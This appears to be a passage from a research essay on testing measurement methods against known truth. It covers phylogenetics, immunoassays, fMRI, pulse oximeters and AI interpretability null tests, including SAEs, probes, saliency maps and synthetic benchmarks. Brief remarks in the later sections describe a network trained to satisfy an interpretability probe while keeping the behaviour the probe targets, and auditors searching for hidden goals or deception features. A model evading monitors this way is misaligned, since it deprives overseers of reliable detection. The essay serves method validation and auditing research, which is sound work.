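Felsenstein could locate the boundary exactly because he had specified the process that generated the data, so he knew the true tree by assumption. He assumed that characters change independently and all follow the same probabilities, which he acknowledged would hardly ever be true. He left readers to decide whether the conditions for failure were so extreme that they amounted to a defence of parsimony. But he did not accept the model's lack of realism as a reason to trust the method, because it means only that nobody knows how the method behaves on real data. Until someone finds out, he argued, biologists should consider their methods "guilty until proven innocent". His argument also partly answers the complaint that an interpretability method's failures on small artificial networks may never occur in real ones. That possibility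 is a reason to run more realistic tests, but it doesn't show that the method works.

In *Success of Phylogenetic Methods in the Four-Taxon Case*, John Huelsenbeck and David Hillis (1993) mapped where 16 tree-building methods succeed and fail. They used a four-species tree with two adjustable lengths, which Su and Townsend (2015) describe in detail in *Utility of characters evolving at diverse rates of evolution*. One length applied to the middle segment and one branch on each side of it, and the other to the remaining two branches. For many combinations of the two lengths, Huelsenbeck and Hillis simulated DNA sequences, ran each method on them, and plotted how often it found the true tree. Parsimony failed in the corner of the plot where two long branches sit on opposite sides of a short middle segment, a region biologists now call the Felsenstein zone.

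The simulations also revealed failures that a proof about unlimited data would not reveal. Lake's method of invariants converged on the right tree everywhere on the map as long as its assumptions held, but it did poorly over most of the map when it had 500 or fewer variable characters.

Parsimony can also find the correct tree only because of its bias towards joining long branches. This happens in what biologists call the Farris zone, where the two long branches really do belong together. If a researcher validated parsimony only on trees like these, its record would look excellent. Su and Townsend therefore calculate a second, stricter score, which counts a character in favour of the true tree only if it changed on the middle segment and nowhere else.

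Felsenstein's alternative was maximum likelihood, which picks the tree that makes the observed data most probable under an explicit model of evolution. It converges on the right tree in his examples, but it needs a model that biologists can believe. According to Su and Townsend, later work found that likelihood and related methods reduce the problem without eliminating it, and that they can produce the wrong tree even when the model is exactly right. Researchers still apply his test to new methods. *Statistical Inconsistency of Error-correction Objectives for Perfect Phylogenies* applies it to methods that build trees by correcting errors in the data.

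### Blood tests that read low when the level is high

An immunoassay uses antibodies to measure a substance in blood. In the common "sandwich" design, one antibody, fixed to a surface, captures the molecule, and a second antibody, which carries a label such as a dye, attaches to another part of it. The machine measures how much label stays on the surface, so a higher concentration normally gives a stronger signal. At very high concentrations, the signal falls, which is called the hook effect. The molecules then outnumber the antibodies, so most capture antibodies and labelled antibodies attach to separate molecules, and few sandwiches form.

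A simplified example shows how misleading a sandwich immunoassay can be. Suppose a test contains 100 capture antibodies and 100 labelled ones, and each binds one molecule permanently. If the sample has *n* molecules and *n* is at most 100, every molecule binds one antibody of each kind, forming a sandwich, and the signal is *n*. If *n* is larger, each molecule has a 100/*n* chance of binding a capture antibody and the same chance of binding a labelled one, so about *n* × (100/*n*)², or 10,000/*n*, sandwiches form. A sample with 200 molecules then gives the same signal as one with 50, and one with 10,000 gives the same signal as one with a single molecule.

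Laboratories can catch this without knowing the true concentration by diluting the sample by a known factor and checking whether the reading falls by the same factor. In the example, diluting the sample of 50 tenfold lowers the signal from 50 to 5, as it should. Diluting the sample of 10,000 tenfold raises the signal from 1 to 10, so the first reading must have been wrong. A hundredfold dilution gives a signal of 100, and multiplying that by 100 gives the true concentration of 10,000.

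*Giant Pituitary Prolactinoma with Falsely Low Serum Prolactin* (Barkan and Chandler, 1998) describes a patient with a very large tumour that produced the hormone prolactin. The test showed the true prolactin level only after the sample was diluted. Doctors usually treat these tumours with drugs, so a falsely low reading can lead to an unnecessary operation. Manufacturers now test their assays with very high known concentrations and report the level above which readings become falsely low. Some assays also wash away the unbound blood before adding the labelled antibody, which removes most of the problem.

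Clinical laboratories test whether other substances interfere with a measurement. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute recommends dividing a pool of serum in two, adding the suspected substance to one half and plain solvent to the other, and comparing the readings. If the difference is too large, the laboratory repeats the test with several concentrations of the suspected substance to find the level at which interference becomes a problem. It doesn't need to know how much of the substance being measured is in the serum, because both halves contain the same amount.

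This works only for substances that somebody thinks to add. Some people's blood contains antibodies that link the two test antibodies together even when the target is absent. In *False Diagnosis and Needless Therapy of Presumed Malignant Disease* (2000), Siegfried Rotmensch and Laurence Cole reported on 12 women whom doctors had diagnosed with a rare cancer because they kept testing positive for the pregnancy hormone hCG. The results were false, but most of the women had already had surgery or chemotherapy. Repeating the same blood test would have given the same wrong result, but testing the women's urine helped expose the error, because hCG passes into urine and the interfering antibodies are too large to.

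A boundary can also start to matter because the patients change. Many assays use the vitamin biotin to attach their antibodies to a surface, and the small amounts in food don't affect the results. Then high-dose biotin supplements became popular. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that the supplements could distort results, and reported that one patient had died after a falsely low reading for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. The assays had always failed at high concentrations of biotin, but few patients had reached such levels before.

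### Brain scans with nothing to find

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers use software to find voxels whose signal follows the timing of a task more closely than chance would explain. Because there are so many voxels, some will pass this test by chance.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Craig Bennett and colleagues showed that brain scans can appear to show activity where there is none if researchers don't correct for the number of statistical tests. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They then analysed the scans as if they came from a living volunteer. With a threshold of *p* < 0.001 for each voxel and no correction,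 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared to respond, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance would produce about eight if the voxels were independent. After standard corrections, no active voxels remained. They also surveyed papers from 2008 and found that between about a quarter and 40%, depending on the journal, had used no such correction.

The salmon scan is a null test, but a single fish can't provide an error rate. The fish also had no heartbeat or breathing, which are major sources of noise in a living brain. The standard corrections worked on the salmon. In *Cluster Failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested whether they also work on human data.

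"Cluster failure" (Eklund et al., 2016) took fMRI scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if each person had been performing a task. The study invented the task timings, drew random groups of 20 or 40 people, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times for each combination of settings, for a total of nearly three million group analyses. The software was supposed to limit the chance of finding any activity anywhere in the brain to 5%, so a correct method should report activity in about 3.6% to 6.4% of each set of 1,000 repetitions.

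Tests that look for clusters performed worst. The user sets an initial threshold, the software joins neighbouring voxels that exceed it, and a statistical formula determines whether the cluster is too large to be due to chance. With an initial threshold of *p* = 0.01, three widely used software packages gave false-positive rates of up to 70%. With a threshold of 0.001, the rates were much closer to 5%, though often still above it. Tests on individual voxels had rates at or below 5%. The cluster formula assumes that the correlation between voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In the real scans it faded more slowly, so noise alone produced larger clusters than the formula predicted. Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in one package, AFNI, but fixing it did not solve the whole problem.

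Their summary at first claimed that the results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies. They later published a correction that replaced the figure with "a number of" studies and limited the concern to weakly significant results. Nichols separately estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster tests with the riskiest threshold. Even in those papers, a large effect could be real.

Several researchers disputed the test itself. Scott Slotnick argued in *Cluster Success* (2017) that the brain stays active at rest, so some of the supposed false positives could be real activity that happened to match the invented timings. This objection is reasonable for the analyses that looked for activity within one group, but much weaker for those that compared two groups drawn at random from the same people. Real activity should not differ systematically between such groups, yet the error rates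 in those comparisons were also well above 5% at the looser threshold. Robert Cox and colleagues, who develop AFNI, responded in *fMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017) with a new noise model that allows for the slower fading, and reported much better error rates.

Eklund and colleagues addressed the criticisms in *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2019). In single-group tests, physiological noise had caused some of the excess errors, and cleaning the data and using a two-sided test lowered the error rate to 5% in every dataset. They still estimated that at least 10% of fMRI studies had used the most problematic cluster method. The dispute changed the estimate of where the method fails and clarified why, but failures remained. It also showed that a null test depends on good evidence that the data contain no effect.

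### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions from blood that doesn't. The device uses only the part of the absorption that rises and falls with the pulse, so anything constant, including skin, should cancel out. Manufacturers calibrate the percentage reading against blood samples from healthy volunteers breathing air with less oxygen than usual.

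In practice the cancellation is imperfect. The first reports of problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues that Medical Brief summarises in *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. For decades after those reports, nobody measured the failure in large numbers of patients.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood samples, which measure oxygen directly, taken from the same patients at nearly the same time. At one hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. At 178 other hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. Because the records contained race but not skin colour, the study could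 not show how the error changes as skin gets darker.

HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) reports on a later study in *The BMJ*, in which a team led by Daniel Martin tested five oximeters on more than 900 intensive-care patients in England. The team measured skin colour directly with an instrument and used arterial blood to find the true oxygen level. All five oximeters gave higher readings for patients with darker skin, by up to 1.5 percentage points on average, and missed more low oxygen levels as skin got darker.

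Even an error of 1.5 points can matter a great deal near a threshold. Suppose a patient's true level is 90%, the oximeter's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a nurse acts on any reading of 92% or below. If the oximeter is unbiased, there is about a 16% chance that it reads above 92% and the nurse does nothing. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, the chance rises to about 40%.

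The usual accuracy test for pulse oximeters could easily miss a 1.5-point bias in readings from people with dark skin. It combines all the volunteers' readings into one root-mean-square error, which the international standard limits to 3 points. In 2013 the FDA recommended that at least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, have dark skin. If the error without the bias is 2 points and 15% of the readings have the bias, the overall error rises only to 2.08. Even if all the volunteers had dark skin, the error would be 2.5 and the oximeter would pass.

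Many manufacturers may not have followed even that recommendation. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, describes an analysis of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. A manufacturer could have tested whether skin colour affected the readings without mentioning it, but a doctor could not tell that from the summary.

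After a safety notice in 2021 and two meetings of outside advisers, the FDA proposed stricter tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It recommends testing more participants and classifying their skin both by an observer's use of a colour chart and by a calculation based on measured skin colour. An oximeter that performs comparably across groups could carry a label to that effect. As of April 2026 the document was still a draft marked "not for implementation", and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. The draft does not cover oximeters sold for sport and general wellness (Healthcare IT News, *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*).

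Some companies have begun to report results by group anyway. For a new sensor, Philips (2026) claims an overall error of 1.6 points and an accuracy difference of less than half a point between light-skinned and dark-skinned groups, at true oxygen levels of 85% to 100%. These are the company's own figures, but buyers can at least see that it tested for a difference between groups.

### What made these tests possible

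Each of these tests used a reference standard, though rarely a full set of right answers. Engineers planted cracks and Martin's team drew arterial blood so they could compare each reading with the truth, while Felsenstein stipulated the truth. A laboratory that dilutes a sample knows only how two readings should be related, and Eklund's team knew only that no one had performed a task. These weaker standards are easier to obtain but catch fewer errors. An assay that always reads 20% too high will pass a dilution test, and a method that never finds anything will pass a null test. Interpretability researchers can use versions of all these standards, for example by planting a mechanism in a network or running a method on a network that has none.

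The investigators also knew what to vary. Crack length, concentration and branch length were fairly obvious choices, but the antibodies that caused wrong hCG test results were not. With oximeters, people had known about the relevant variable for decades but had sampled too little of its range. The Department of Defense advises engineers to define "size" explicitly and choose a measure on which similar targets produce similar signals, which it says is especially important for shapeless targets such as corrosion. Hidden goals in a neural network are probably more like corrosion than cracks. Before researchers can draw a detection curve for a network, they need to choose a variable to use in place of crack length. A poor choice would give a neat curve that doesn't predict what the method will miss elsewhere.

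Finally, the object has to stay similar enough for a boundary found in one place to apply in another. A crack in a test piece behaves much like a crack of the same size and shape in an engine made of the same metal, but the handbook still calls for periodic checks on the test pieces. The biotin failures happened after patients' habits changed. Neural networks are less stable than metal parts or patients, because developers replace them often and can train them in ways that alter the activations a method reads. Inspecting a crack doesn't make it harder to see, but a network trained to satisfy a probe might learn to do so while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. Instruments that check themselves during use, such as some satellite navigation receivers, rely less on an old map of their failures, but a map of an interpretability method's limits needs to specify which networks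 it covers and how they were trained.

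## What do interpretability methods report when there is nothing to find?

Eklund's team had to assume that resting brains contained no response to an invented task, and critics could dispute that. Interpretability researchers can make a network that has learned nothing by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, keeping its size and shape the same. They then run the method on it. If the method still returns tidy features or sensible-looking heatmaps, getting similar results from the trained network is weak evidence that the method is detecting something the network learned.

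*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after Bennett's salmon, lists such results for saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm. It also describes a statistical test for whether a finding is specific to the trained network or would also appear in a random one.

### Running a null test

The researcher first chooses a score for the method's output, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples. She runs the method on the trained network and gets a score *T*. Then she randomises the weights, runs the whole method again from the beginning, and writes down the new score. She repeats this with fresh random weights until she has *B* null scores, and computes

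*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as *T*) / (*B* + 1).

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, *T* would come from the same distribution as the null scores, so it would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores and would rank first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). With *B* = 20, a trained network that beats every random one therefore gets *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If one random network matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With *B* = 100, the lowest possible *p* is 0.0099.

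Running the whole method includes repeating every choice the researcher made. Suppose she probes all twelve layers of a network, compares each with the same layer in 20 random networks, and reports the best one. If training had made no difference and the layers' scores were independent, she would still have a 44% chance of finding at least one layer with *p* below 0.05. She can avoid this by also picking the best layer in each random network and comparing the trained network's best layer with those.

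Twenty repetitions take little compute for a probe but a lot for some other methods. An SAE of the kind discussed below takes about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so 20 null runs would take about ten days on that processor.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made the idea well known in interpretability with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers one layer at a time, starting at the output end, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals at each stage. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that follows only positive signals back from the output to the pixels, produced nearly the same maps until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some methods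 again produced maps much like the normal ones. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produced similar pictures. A method that mostly highlights edges could have produced the twenty dog maps described earlier.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue that comparing saliency maps from trained and random networks can mislead because the choice of task confounds the comparison. If each image holds one object on a plain background, almost any map that responds to the image will highlight the object, so the two networks' maps will agree because of the image. Using simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the earlier conclusions may have come from the choice of task rather than from faults in the methods.

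Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) made two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Randomising from the output end leaves the lower layers intact, and a channel with large activations in those layers will probably still have a large effect on the output after the layers above are randomised. An accurate map should therefore still partly resemble the original. They also showed that maps made of random noise score very well on the test, because the noise is different each time.

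The result also depends on how researchers measure resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, and some maps still emphasised the same pixels after randomisation but differed from the originals in whether those pixels counted for or against the answer. Those maps would score as similar to the originals only on a measure that ignores the sign.

These objections make the test a poor way to rank methods, but a very bad result is still informative. If a map barely changes when someone scrambles the layers that choose between "dog" and "cat", the map can't contain much information about how those layers chose.

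### Probes and the information in plain words

A probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the representation doesn't encode the property being tested. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When they tested probes for parts of speech, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate, but the neural network was much better at the control task. Its high accuracy was therefore weaker evidence about the representation.

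The *Dead Salmons* demonstration keeps the real labels but randomises the network, the reverse of a control task. Researchers gave BERT, Google's 2018 language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged the activations over the words in each sentence and tested whether the averages were related to the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Some of the main directions of variation correlated with sentiment at *p* < 0.05, though the researchers don't expect these correlations to survive a correction for multiple tests. The result from a probe trained to predict sentiment was harder to dismiss, because the probe did better than chance on sentences it had not trained on.

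A linear probe can classify sentiment from a BERT with random weights because the random layers blur the information about which words are present but don't remove it. The model still starts from a fixed vector for each word, and the average of those vectors over a sentence weights each word by how often it appears. Random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the probe can partly recover the word frequencies from the average. To classify sentiment, it only needs to learn that words like "wonderful" and "awful" point in different directions.

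*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* then applies the *p*-value above, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its lead over the random copies grew in the later layers, and single words often reveal a film review's verdict, which leaves little for a trained network to add. Sentences such as "not nearly as bad as I feared" would be a better test.

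In a second experiment the probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random copies. This is fairly weak evidence for any particular layer, because 100 copies cannot produce a *p*-value below 0.0099, and a standard Bonferroni correction for twelve layers would require one of about 0.0042 or less.

### Readable features in random networks

SAEs face a similar problem on a larger scale, because researchers often judge them by whether their features are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The first version was the normal trained model, and the second was the same model before training. Two more had random weights with the same mean and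 variance as each trained weight matrix, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The last version, a control, kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

To score each feature, a large language model read passages that activated it, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to judge which words in other passages the feature responded to. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the networks grew.

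One feature from a fully randomised network shows how this can happen. It responded to "Stark" in the names of an orchestra from Starkville, a lighting company and Tony Stark. The automatic description, that it stood for people or entities with authority over something, was wrong, but a feature that always fires on the same token is easy to recognise in new text. In the control, the token "Stark" had no consistent vector, so a feature could not learn to respond to it.

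Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did distinguish trained networks from random ones, the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. Let *qᵢ* be the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *i*. The entropy, −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*, is zero if the feature fires on one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, and some features fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions. In random networks it stayed low, and features that fired on many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. An average interpretability score hides this difference because a feature for "the token *Stark*" can score as high as one for an abstract idea that many words can express.

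The features an SAE finds in a random network may be real. Suppose the input to a layer is *Dz*, where *z* is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of *D* are the feature directions. If the layer multiplies this by a random matrix *W*, the result is (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse features pointing in new directions. An SAE that recovers them has described the activations correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and in toy experiments they found some evidence that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. Their result therefore counts against inferring learned computation from readable features. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and they cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and of chess models in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones.

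### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

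The table gives their results for one SAE design on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative feature for a concept. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

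| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing scores show why a raw score needs a baseline. The trained SAE scores 0.721, which is 0.221 above random guessing (0.50), but the SAE with random directions scores 0.692. Learning the directions therefore adds only 0.029. About 87% of the gain comes without learning them, probably because a dictionary of nearly 74,000 features will contain some that line up with a concept by luck. The 0.029 difference is also not statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE with three random seeds, and the spread of the results gives the difference a standard error of about 0.017, so it would have to be around 0.04 to be significant.

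Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 of editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The random decoder came close on probing but did badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure therefore overstates how well any single baseline performs.

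The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction can satisfy this by becoming 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, where *r* is the random start and *f* is any direction at right angles to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which nearly every direction is almost at right angles to *r*, so each decoder direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful feature, compared with the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with a random start. That rules out close alignment but still allows a good deal of learning, so the fully random decoder is a cleaner test.

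Some of the editing comparisons could not have shown much. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. A similar score from a random baseline in those layers may only mean that neither SAE could edit anything.

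Even with these qualifications, the study gives good reason to distrust a probing or interpretability score reported without a baseline. Its interpretability scores, calculated with a method similar to that of Heap and colleagues, were 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

### Choosing what to randomise

Heap and colleagues tested whether the network's training affects the score, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the SAE's training does. A method could pass one test and fail the other. Different ways of altering the network to create a null also test different things.

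Randomising every weight shows whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them shows what the deeper layers contribute. *Dead Salmons* uses this second control to test a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and after passing through random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, so it was certainly not chance. The trained layers do improve the map, but a reader who saw only the final probe score would credit them with geographic information that was mostly already in the embeddings.

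Reinitialising a single block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. The result can be hard to interpret because later layers then receive activations unlike those in training, and the finding may disappear for that reason alone.

Another null randomly rotates the activations at one layer, which preserves every length and angle. This makes sense for a claim about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them together. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. Every null score then equals the real one, so *p* is always 1 and no linear probe can pass the test.

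Partly trained checkpoints, which many developers save, make a stricter null than random weights. If a method finds a "multiplication circuit" in a checkpoint that can't yet multiply, the circuit probably doesn't perform multiplication, though it may be a part that the network later uses to multiply.

None of these baselines is quite right for an auditor looking for a hidden goal. A random network lacks not only a hidden goal but also language, knowledge and ordinary goals. A probe that responds to any talk of secrets would easily score higher on a trained model than on random networks, but it would also raise false alarms on a harmless model that writes spy novels. The auditor needs null scores from fully trained models without the hidden goal, which are more expensive to make and harder to verify as free of it.

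### Limits of a passed test

A method that passes a null test has responded to something that training changed, but it may still be wrong about what that thing does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) studies the common practice of choosing SAE features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour, then switching them off to change the behaviour. In one example, a larger Gemma model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this rate, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40%.

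Guo and colleagues picked that example after the fact, but their broader results support the same conclusion. They used a linear probe to predict whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the model's output, and it got the direction right in only 17–35% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91–97% of cases. All these models were trained, and the features did vary with the behaviour, so a comparison with random networks would not have exposed the problem.

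A method that passes a test may also have missed much of what is there. Explained variance is the only measure on which trained SAEs beat every random baseline, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a high value means that an SAE has found the true features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. The SAEs would most likely have missed a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model deceives its user.

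## What do the methods miss when the right answer is known?

A null test can catch a method that reports something that isn't there, but to find what the method misses or gets wrong, researchers need a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers can explain this chip at every level, from single transistors to how it fetches and carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), then analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

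### Neuroscience on a games console

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing what an animal loses when the region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, removing one at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

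The other analyses misled in different ways:

- Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five that Jonas and Kording display had a direct role in setting that brightness.
- An algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring found several "types", though the chip has only one physical type. Some groups did match a function, such as storing a value or inverting a signal.
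- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (both store numbers). But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.
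- A method that summarised all the activity as six underlying signals found some that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. This was correct but explained little about how the chip processes information.

Many of these readings were accurate. Some transistors were necessary for starting Donkey Kong, but it would be wrong to conclude that starting the game was their function. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with activation patching when they find that a component matters for a task and conclude that the task is the component's function.

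The study doesn't locate a failure boundary, because Jonas and Kording mostly judged the results by whether they led to understanding, which is hard to score. Their choice of behaviour also made the test harder, since starting a game uses many functions at once. They suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. They advise trying methods first on artificial systems whose workings are known, and interpretability researchers have since built several of these.

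### Programs inside transformers

One approach is to write the network by hand. Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program then specifies exactly which circuit a method should find. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that these networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A circuit-finding method could do well on such a network because it contains so little besides the circuit.

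Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain a given circuit. They started with an existing technique, interchange intervention training. In this technique, researchers assign each variable in a simple program to a component of the network, then run the program and the network on two inputs. They replace a variable's value in the first run with its value from the second, do the same for the matching component, and train the network until its output matches the program's.

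This can leave computation in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 with the first of its three components. Suppose the first component computes this, but the second adds *x* to the output and the third subtracts *x*. The network gives the right answers and passes every swap on the first component, even though the other two also affect the output. Their stricter version also swaps values in the components that should not affect the output, and penalises any change in it.

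The resulting collection contains 86 small transformers with known circuits, and Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which tests connections and discards those that make little difference, clearly beat a method that selects whole components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier work on natural networks had not settled which of the two was better. A faster method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC.

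Even the strict training only keeps the unused components from varying the output on the task's own inputs. They can still add a constant to the output or behave differently on other inputs. Each network also performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues say this gives it too few features to show superposition, so they did not use the collection to test SAEs.

### Artificial activations with known features

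To test SAEs, a researcher can skip the network and make only the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate each activation as

**a** = Σ *cᵢ* **d***ᵢ* + **b**,

where **d***ᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *cᵢ* is its strength (zero when the feature is inactive), and **b** is a constant. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

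They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 features, and matched every SAE feature to the most similar true feature. They calculated each SAE feature's precision (how often the true feature is active when the SAE feature is) and recall (how often the SAE feature is active when the true feature is). The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Letting the SAEs use more features at once raised recall but lowered precision.

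Simple probes trained with the correct labels had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear classifier could therefore read the information from the activations, but the SAEs did not recover all of it. The probes had a large advantage because their training labels specified which features to find.

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its features one at a time, choosing whichever best explains what the earlier ones left unexplained. It reproduced the activations better than any other design but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its match to the true features got worse. A researcher who chose SAEs by explained variance would therefore have preferred this design, and would have been more confident in it when the features shared fewer dimensions.

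Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features in their own artificial data, but this score and the F1 of 0.88 measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over the features in the SAE, so a true feature that the SAE never learned does not lower the score. An SAE with 4,096 features could have a perfect F1 and still miss three quarters of the 16,384 true features. Korznikov and colleagues measure the share of true features recovered, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know.

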